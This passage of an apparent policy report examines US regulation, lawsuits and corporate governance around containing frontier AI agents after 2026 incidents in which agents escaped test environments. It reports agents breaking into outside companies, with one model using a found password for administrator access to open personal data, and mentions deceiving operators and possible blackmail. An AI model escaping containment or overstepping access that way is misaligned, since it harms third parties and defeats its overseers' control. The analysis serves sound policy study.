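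Embedded evaluators could help with one weakness of the existing rules, because they can see how a company treats models the public never sees. But the company that invites them decides what they may look at, and they have no power to stop a training run.

Campaigners thought promises of this kind were too weak. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders. They welcomed the companies' progress on transparency but argued that it would keep falling short without binding federal standards.

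The administration instead produced another voluntary agreement. On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
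- An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work, and has problems fixed.
- An external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the outsiders, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The promise about hacking amounts to a containment commitment. It covers training as well as released products, so its aim is broader than that of the 2023 White House commitments or the sandboxes in the EU's Code.

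The accord is much weaker as a standard. It sets no minimum strength for the barriers and provides no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could hire different auditors who use different tests, and both could report success. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which might eventually fill this gap. The accord imposes no legal penalty on a company that breaks its word.

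### Investigations and California's lawsuit

State and federal officials began investigating AI companies without a new law. An official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Several state attorneys general have said they are investigating breaches linked to OpenAI's models, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

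California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month. He said at the time that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco, in the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. Eight other states had sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others.

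In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state makes four main allegations about OpenAI's safeguards:

- OpenAI knew that its models could behave destructively and deceptively, yet deliberately left out or removed their protections during training and experiments.
- It tested those models in a "flawed and exploitable" environment without proper oversight, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable".
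- It told the public that it kept its tests under strict control, while failing to follow its own internal policies.
- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's resources.

The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

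No court has tested these claims, but OpenAI's own technical report supports parts of them. Agents were reaching the internet by late May, and staff let a suspicious test continue after an alert on 27 June. The state's most widely reported figure comes from its allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. The state also complains that OpenAI withheld details of these incidents, so the number doesn't show how many of them affected outsiders or did any damage.

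The title page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and doesn't mention SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI. The claim that OpenAI misled people depends on what the company had promised, so a developer that never described its sandboxes would be less exposed to such a claim. The nuisance claim depends on danger to the public and could reach a developer that promised nothing, but Bonta would have to persuade the court that a company's internal AI tests can create a public nuisance.

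He wants financial penalties and a court order requiring OpenAI to develop and test its models safely. If he wins, a judge may have to decide what safe testing involves, and California would have something close to a containment standard for one company. The October practices would be an obvious source of future requirements, but they would be less useful for judging what OpenAI did in July, because the agencies published them three months later.

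OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). He pointed to the company's technical report, the independent report it commissioned, its notices to affected organisations and its new safeguards. His first point is partly right, since Anthropic's and Google's models also broke into real companies. But OpenAI had two months of warnings before the Hugging Face attack. Its work since then may affect what a court orders, but does not show whether its earlier precautions were adequate.

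The suit also has a political downside for California. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to an August report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

### Polls and the midterm elections

Most Americans wanted more control over AI, although the polls reveal little about containment in particular.

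In an AP-NORC poll conducted in September, 64% thought AI had been developing "too fast", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). That answer could reflect worry about jobs or schools as easily as worry about agents attacking computers. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reported in June that 65% of respondents to an earlier Annenberg Public Policy Center survey thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. That survey came before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't explain its results. They suggest that the administration's preference for light regulation was unpopular even among many of its own voters.

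Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% called the two together a "crucial or major factor".

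This result is hard to interpret because it combines AI and data centres. On the same day, voters approved more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres, which many people oppose because of the electricity and water they use. Some of the 56% may have had no opinion about how OpenAI tests its models.

The elections matter more for who will write the next bills. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House and wants federal safety standards, with verification by independent bodies and fines for violations. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, could become its chair. A bipartisan group of House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and help Congress respond.

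### What the federal bills would require

By December members of Congress had several overlapping proposals. Few of them would directly require a developer to contain a model during training.

| Proposal | Containment duty | Who must comply | Who would act or enforce | What triggers action | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | None stated, but officials would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for bigger companies | Commerce Department; federal and participating state attorneys general | Safety incidents; imminent catastrophic risk for an emergency order | In House committees; a sponsor is rewriting it |
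| AI Kill Switch Act | Only the ability to stop a system | Companies with very costly systems that earn at least $500 million a year | Department of Homeland Security | A serious incident outside testing | In a House committee |
| American AI Security Act | None; government review of dangerous abilities | Developers of covered models | Commerce Department and NSA | First release or a major change | In House committees |
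| Stop Rogue AI Act | Standards for using agents securely, with several layers of defence | Organisations that use agents | NIST would write the standards | Use of AI agents | Proposed in the House |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A pause and a ban in place of containment | Developers of advanced AI | A new federal agency | The bill's definition of superintelligence | Introduced in both houses |
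| Cantwell's framework | Yes: standards that address escapes from testing | Frontier developers | Undecided | Stricter review for dangerous or self-improving systems | Principles without bill text |
| Anthropic's draft | Safety plans and tests; escape can justify halting a model | The largest developers | Commerce Department, through a federal judge | A near-term risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Private draft shared with Congress |

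The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, though they had been working on its ideas since at least June. In a statement from Trahan's office, co-sponsor Erin Houchin referred to a model that "broke out of its own developer's testing environment", but the bill's text contains no explicit duty to build a sandbox or restrict a model's network access.

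The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers weight security, incident response, decisions about internal use and other subjects. A new under secretary for AI security would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, and those requirements could include containment. A developer is "large" if it has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years.

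The bill improves on California's law by requiring developers to report "loss of control" of a frontier model whether or not anyone died or was injured, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have been reportable. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office puts the penalty at up to $1 million per violation per day. A 30-day violation could therefore cost $30 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

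It also partly addresses who is qualified to check a developer. The Commerce Department would license independent verification organisations, and each of the very largest developers would have to hire one. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and explain its methods. It could lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. Unlike Illinois's auditors, these organisations would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough.

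The bill's standard for safeguards is loose. They are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Assessors could disagree widely about the benefits of a model that might cure diseases, and the standard doesn't specify how strong a sandbox has to be. The under secretary could also raise the computing and spending thresholds for coverage but not lower them, so if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the bill.

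The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. As in California's law, a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. Anthropic's draft uses similar thresholds, but the government would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The court requirement gives developers more protection against a mistaken or political order but slows the government. Neither process is likely to stop an attack already under way, since OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems within hours. An order could still prevent the developer from starting another dangerous run.

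Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report incidents within 15 days. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others. It would therefore probably not have covered the Hugging Face attack.

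The American AI Security Act has a related gap, because its reviews would come after RL training and much of the testing were over. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the bill on 10 November to make the June order's voluntary reviews compulsory. According to MeriTalk, developers would give the NSA access to a model for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension, and would generally have to implement its recommendations. The government would still learn from the review which models need strong containment in future work.

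Gottheimer's other proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have NIST develop and maintain standards for organisations that use agents. The standards might help protect companies such as Hugging Face, or limit what a developer's own employees let an agent do. They are less clearly suited to a training run, in which the developer is still changing the agent.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, sponsored by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress creates an agency to protect the public. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to enter secured systems without authorisation. If that alone were enough, some 2026 models might already qualify. A pause would avoid the need to prove that a sandbox works, but it would also stop a great deal of harmless research. The sponsors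 would also have to decide what containment would be good enough for the pause to end.

Cantwell's framework comes closest to a containment standard. It would have NIST set standards for frontier models that address "escaping secure testing environments", with continuous testing by the government and third parties and independent audits of compliance. An aide told Roll Call that outside testers might be well suited to examining whether agents can deceive their operators and escape (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). The framework leaves penalties for later negotiation and doesn't specify how strong the barriers would have to be, though these are the issues most likely to cause a fight.

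Two other bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let victims sue the developers and operators of agents over hacking incidents. Poor containment could then cost developers money even without a detailed standard, although a victim would first have to find out who was responsible.

Any of these bills that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse and need to be reintroduced. Lieu wants to pass his before then. Even if the FRONTIER Act became law in January 2027, officials would have until July to write the minimum requirements, and developers would not have to publish their frameworks until January 2028.

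### Who should write the rules

The Trump administration prefers companies to regulate themselves. Trump regards AI as critical to competing with other countries and to the stock market, and the June order rejects "overly burdensome regulation". The White House contrasts its work "hand-in-hand with American industry" with what it calls the Biden administration's top-down approach, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026).

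Voluntary measures have the advantage of speed. The government finished its voluntary testing framework in two months, and the companies signed the accord ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Congress passed none of its main bills in that time. But developers had been publishing safety frameworks for years, and OpenAI still didn't stop its tests in June, nor did Anthropic check its network connections. Self-policing worked better after the incidents became public, when companies had a strong reason to be seen fixing problems.

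The administration has also tried to stop states from imposing their own rules. In February it called a Utah Republican's AI safety bill "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In July the FTC sought comments on a statement that federal rules can implicitly override conflicting state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no such power (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

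Many technology companies would accept federal rules if these replaced the states' rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

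Those figures cover AI laws in general and add little to the case on containment. The FRONTIER Act's override was aimed mainly at the closely related laws of California, New York and Illinois, and a company can probably comply with all three using much the same documents. The companies' better argument is that developers can't build a different training cluster for every state, and an agent that escapes in one state can attack a server in another. A single national requirement therefore makes sense if it is strong enough.

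The campaigners' letter to the Senate disputed that last condition. They want "the government, not AI companies" to set binding standards, with compulsory independent audits before both internal and public deployment. They would let states go further than Congress. In a report carried by ArcaMax, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would turn the states' minimum rules into a "federal ceiling".

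As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. A state could arguably still require a sandbox, but it might be unable to demand the reports and audits needed to check that developers use one. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far. It also asked Congress not to override state laws until their federal replacements are ready, in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases.

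On 19 November Trahan proposed turning the bill into a federal floor, so that more protective state laws would stand. Obernolte had not agreed to this by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. A floor looks like the safer choice for containment for now, because Congress would otherwise replace state laws with requirements that federal officials have not yet written.

A floor may cost the bill Republican votes it needs. Senate rules generally require 60 votes to end debate on a bill, so the Democrats' 56 seats leave them four short. Trump could also veto whatever passes. If everyone voted, overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 House members, so the Democrats would need 11 more votes in the Senate and up to 31 more in the House.

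## Who finances and oversees frontier AI projects

While Congress debates binding rules, a developer's investors, lenders and directors could demand better containment. They fund training runs or can replace the executives who order them. The most detailed evidence about them comes from Anthropic's prospectus, a disclosure to investors that the company had to publish before it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

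### From early backers to the public markets

Anthropic raised $124.6 million in its first funding round, in May 2021, and about $11.1 billion in total by November 2024, according to Notice's *Anthropic Report* (2024). Askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as an early backer. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX also invested early, and after it collapsed, its estate sold a stake of roughly 8% for a reported $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Other investors include venture capital firms and sovereign wealth funds.

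Later, more of the money came from companies that also sell Anthropic its computing. Augment puts Amazon's total commitment at up to $33 billion, part of which depends on milestones. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025), Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. That purchase is twice the most the two companies might invest. Such investors can gain from extra training both as owners and as suppliers, so they have less reason than most to ask for slower training.

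Anthropic's last private funding round, in May 2026, raised $65 billion and valued the company at $965 billion, according to Fiegerman (2026) in *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*. The company also brought in $33.2 billion in revenue from customers in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to Moran (2026) in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*.

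Developers also borrow. In 2025 seven banks gave Anthropic a credit line of $2.5 billion, and OpenAI already had one of $4 billion, according to Insider.gr's *H Anthropic έκλεισε χρηματοδότηση 2,5 δισ. δολαρίων*. AI companies as a whole issued about $466 billion of bonds in 2026, more than four times the previous year's pace, according to the finance lecturer Marta Khomyn in CNA's *Anthropic’s record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights growing risks* (2026).

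Other developers rely on different sources of funding. Google and Meta have large advertising businesses. SpaceX now owns xAI, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes, and raised $85.7 billion from its own listing in June. OpenAI has postponed its listing until at least 2027 and is seeking private money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

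Each source of money gives the funder a different kind of influence. The share classes in the table come from Anthropic's prospectus, as described in NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

| Who provides the money | What they hold at Anthropic | What they could do about a risky training run |
|---|---|---|
| Public investors | Class A shares | Vote, but the founders can outvote all of them together |
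| Strategic partners such as Google and Amazon | Mainly Class N shares, and supply contracts | No general vote; they can bargain as suppliers |
| Banks and bondholders | Debt | No vote; they can demand repayment after a default |
| Customers | Service contracts | Spend less or change supplier |

### Who can stop a run at OpenAI

OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. It agreed the terms with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who require its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, to focus on safety and security. The foundation appoints every director of the company, and the foundation's safety and security committee can veto decisions on safety and could, in principle, stop a release.

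Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, doubts that this changes much. He points out that nearly every foundation director also sits on the company's board, and says that Sam Altman chose the current board himself (Gioino 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). For the foundation to stop a training run, directors who had approved it on the company's board would have to veto it.

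OpenAI's nonprofit directors have used their strongest power, firing the chief executive, once. In November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety concerns. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board took him back. The directors who had focused on safety then lost their seats, and Fried concludes that they achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

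He and Idan Reiter compare this with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. Its owner, Unilever, had accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors decided to stop the brand's sales through its Israeli licensee. Unilever overrode them the next year and gave the licensee permanent rights.

Both cases suggest that a legal power is of limited use when employees or owners can make it too damaging to exercise. But dismissing a popular chief executive is far more drastic than stopping a training run, so the 2023 episode is weak evidence on whether staff would resist a pause. OpenAI paused training several times in 2026. Its published explanations describe the pauses as company decisions under its own safety rules and do not mention a veto by the foundation.

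Fried also thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 terms if its structure lowers the price of a future listing. California's attorney general is now suing the company over the Hugging Face attack, which should make him harder to persuade.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and it has a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose members have no financial interest in the company. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. The trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive or halt a run. It would have to appoint directors willing to do so, which might take weeks, so it is poorly suited to handling an escape in progress.

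Directors chosen by the trust became a majority of Anthropic's board only on 14 April 2026, according to the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston. Under the text reproduced in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the last step in giving the trust the right to choose a majority would come on 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever was earlier. Notice's figures put the total above $6 billion in 2024. The trust may therefore have had the right earlier without using it, but the funding figures alone don't show whether it did, because the eight months would start only when the board made its determination.

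Investors could also abolish the trust. Its designers explained in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a supermajority of stockholders would act as a check on the trustees, and that the required majority would grow over time. Fried considers this a strength, because trustees who can lose their positions will avoid reckless decisions. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warns, however, that such an agreement could easily leave the trust powerless in practice, even if nobody intended that. The disagreement is partly about whether it is worse for the trust to harm the business or to be too weak. A trust that investors can remove won't do much damage to the business, but it may also yield to them in the very case for which Anthropic created it.

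The listing then moved much of the power to the founders. A new company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Any four founders can decide an ordinary vote, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Each founder's personal shares add 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together the founders therefore have about 61% of the vote, though they own only around a tenth of the company.

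A founder can sell or give away 98% of their shares and still keep a vote in the Class F share. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, the check that Fried described in June now belongs mainly to people who work at Anthropic.

This arrangement lets the company resist shareholders who want faster releases, but it leaves outsiders little recourse if the founders want to go faster. Anthropic's safety policy lets executives, the board and the trust block a major advance in capability at certain points, but Zvi found few firm commitments in it for them to enforce.

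Most recorded restraint has come from management. The prospectus cites the limited release of Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and a decision not to build image and video generators. The second decision also freed computing power for safety and other research, so it wasn't purely a sacrifice for safety. Fried said in June that nobody had yet tested the trust under pressure.

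### Founder control at Google, Meta and xAI

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have ever given guardians of the company's mission power over investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. The other large AI developers have no comparable arrangement. At Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, founders hold shares with extra votes that let them outvote everyone else. SpaceX's listing concentrated power in Elon Musk's hands, which also gives him control of xAI.

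A founder with voting control could order strict containment immediately and ignore complaints about the cost, but investors who want containment can't force the founder to adopt it. At Meta, shareholder activists spent years raising children's safety at annual meetings, but the company resisted and they didn't have the votes to make it act. They had identified a real danger to the company, which agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle the issue.

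### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic's suppliers, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, led a separate $26 billion purchase.

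CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its October filing to disclosing risks to investors. The first risk listed is that its models have behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" and may do so again. Anthropic also warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper safeguards.

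The prospectus also disclosed the four cases in which Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems, adding some detail to the company's earlier accounts. The sessions involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information.

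According to IBTimes UK, the filing attributes the open connection to a configuration error by the outside testing partner. In July, Anthropic had blamed a misunderstanding with that partner. The difference matters to investors because a supplier's mistake is much easier to fix than a developer's failure to check its own tests. The filing does acknowledge that Anthropic's monitoring doesn't cover every internal and external use of its models.

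In *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026), Axios' Madison Mills called the filing unusually candid. Zvi thought it played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. They can both be right, since a long list of warnings doesn't show which ones the company expects to matter. Investors also could not judge Anthropic's safety effort from its spending. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, the draft prospectus did not state how much the company spends on safety research. In a separate post, the company said safety used 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July.

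### How fixed payments raise the price of a pause

Anthropic's October filing listed about $750 billion of computing commitments. The amended version listed $900.9 billion of long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with about half due by the end of 2030. Zvi cites reporting that Anthropic must pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion "regardless of actual usage".

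A developer that rents computers by the hour saves money when it pauses a training run, but one that has committed to minimum payments owes them even if the computers stand idle. Anthropic owes about $70 billion over the 12 months after its last financial report, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic closes first day at $97.17 after record $1.5 trillion IPO*. At that rate, roughly $8 billion would fall due during a six-week pause like the one it began in November.

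Anthropic would owe that $8 billion with or without the pause, so the pause would cost it only what the computers would otherwise have produced. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least two-thirds of the company's computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic says its customers want more computing than it has, so it could serve them with some of the machines the pause would idle. A short pause in training may therefore cost much less than the contracts suggest.

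A long delay in releases is more expensive. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If the company released nothing for six months, it would have no models that new to sell, and some customers would move to competitors with newer ones. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that safety measures could slow its progress relative to less careful rivals.

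Linked defaults are another danger. Mills reports that if Anthropic fails to meet certain obligations, it could trigger defaults elsewhere, have to repay debt early and lose access to computing. For example, a hypothetical developer owes a cloud company $1 billion this month and its bondholders $5 billion in 2030. It pauses a release, earns less than expected and misses this month's payment. If the bond terms treat that as a default, the bondholders can demand their $5 billion immediately. The developer now needs $6 billion, and the cloud company may switch off the machines the developer needs to earn revenue.

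Anthropic has $6.2 billion of debt. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) puts its cash at about $230 billion, more than three times the next year's $70 billion bill. HeadTopics' *Anthropic Raises $81 Billion in Record IPO, Closes First Day at $97.17* also describes that bill as manageable, because revenue was running at $81 billion a year by the end of October.

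If half of the $900.9 billion falls due by the end of 2030, payments after the first year would average about $120 billion a year. Anthropic would then need revenue well above its current level just to pay for computing, and a long pause would be much harder to afford. A developer with the same contracts and less cash would face the problem sooner.

### Whether investors have asked for containment

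The listing gave critics a chance to demand conditions while Anthropic needed investors' money. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Dario Amodei that the company's risks "demand greater scrutiny before they become intertwined with the public capital markets". In a post on 18 November, she complained that Anthropic had failed to answer for the danger to Americans' retirement savings, and called on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to protect investors. Both appear in Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026).

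David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made a similar demand, although he has long accused Anthropic of exploiting fears about safety. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September with a warning about AI, Sacks said Anthropic's listing "must be paused" until somebody had investigated Coxon's claims. Campaigners published an open letter against the listing, and Coxon joined a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the first day of trading, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports.

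None of this stopped the sale. The SEC reviews whether a company has told investors what they need to know, but has no mandate to judge whether the company's sandboxes work. Analysts treated governance mainly as a question of who would control the company. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) gave Anthropic 8.0 for "governance optionality" and expected to revise that score to between 5.5 and 8.5 once the prospectus settled matters such as founder control. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's duty to the public could lead some investors to pay less for its shares.

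Prices give little sign that the escapes hurt Anthropic or OpenAI. Both companies were private in July, so neither had a daily share price that could fall when the news broke. In early October, after most of the incidents had become public, prospective buyers still thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered their estimates to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and again after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. Anthropic still sold its shares at a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including employees' stock.

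OpenAI's target valuation of $1.25 trillion is two and a half times what it was worth in October 2025, though no sale has been completed at the target price. Its revenue also grew quickly. The escapes may have held down both companies' valuations, but any such effect was smaller than that of investors' enthusiasm for the business.

Lenders have more immediate reasons to be cautious. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, just below investment grade, and the industry's huge spending has helped push up borrowing rates. Expensive credit could slow data centre construction, but it would affect careful and careless developers equally. A lender worried about the next payment may also want a developer to resume selling a model it has paused.

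Insurers could in theory do better, because they can inspect a business before covering it and charge more if its safeguards are poor. That gives the business a reason to improve before anything goes wrong. But Anthropic told investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If insurers exclude such losses from their policies, they have no reason to inspect the containment meant to prevent them. The developer then pays for any damage itself, up to the value of everything it owns.

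Investors may also lose influence. Anthropic has indicated that it probably won't sell more shares to raise money for the foreseeable future. Shareholders can still trade existing shares, which affects the wealth of founders and employees, but the company no longer needs to persuade investors to fund its next large training run.

### The case for disclosure and liability

Markets arguably do restrain developers. Amodei has argued that business customers want models they can control and understand, so safety helps Anthropic sell its products, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). A company that kept losing control of its agents would struggle to sell them to banks or hospitals. This argument is stronger for released products than for containment during training, which customers don't see.

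Anthropic now has to report regularly to shareholders, who can sue if it misleads them about something important. That gives it a financial reason to describe incidents accurately, which no voluntary safety framework does. But broad warnings also protect the company, because shareholders who have read 93 pages of risks will struggle to claim they weren't warned. The law also protects people who buy the shares, and the victims of an AI's escape may not own any.

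Khomyn objects that disclosure works only when investors can price a risk and choose to avoid it. She argues that nobody knows how to price a catastrophe, and that ordinary savers have difficulty avoiding AI because, by her estimate, about 44% of the value of an S&P 500 index fund depends on how well AI does. Her argument about pricing is weaker for incidents like those of 2026, whose costs investors could at least estimate. She favors compulsory testing and clear liability because she considers safety a public good that companies will underprovide if left to the market.

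Liability seems the more promising of the two checks. Meta's settlement shows that legal claims can cost a company billions even when its founder can ignore shareholder votes. Anthropic already faces a lawsuit from advocacy groups that accuse it and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. Anthropic's $230 billion in cash gives plaintiffs a strong reason to sue and means the company could pay damages.

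The law on harm by AI agents is still unsettled. In its IPO prospectus, Anthropic warns that customers might sue it even over agents they configured and supervised themselves, and that legal doctrines built around human decisions may not fit, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. Until courts decide such cases, investors can't easily estimate what an escape would cost the company. A victim who claims negligence would also have to show what a careful developer would have done, which is difficult without an agreed containment standard.

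## Why containment standards have been slow to emerge

Babcock and colleagues had described most of the techniques for containing an AI by 2017, but US agencies published guidance on containing agents during training only in October 2026. By December nobody had turned it into a binding standard. Seven explanations for the delay have some support, and several can be true at once. A good explanation has to account for decades with very little activity, a burst of voluntary measures within three months of the July incidents, and the continued lack of a US law.

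### Developers pay for containment, but others suffer much of the harm

Suppose, using invented figures, that containing a series of tests would cost a developer $20 million and prevent $60 million in expected harm. Society would gain $40 million overall. But if the developer would bear only $15 million of the harm, through repairs, lost customers and compensation, it would spend more on containment than it saved, so it would decline. It would pay for containment if it bore more than $20 million of the harm, which is a third of the total.

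*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) found a similar gap. In its economic model, a company that supplies a language model to competing businesses may spend too little on safety because it isn't fully paid for the benefit. The paper covers risks such as toxic output and misinformation. The gap should be wider for containment, since no customer pays a developer to keep its agents out of other people's servers.

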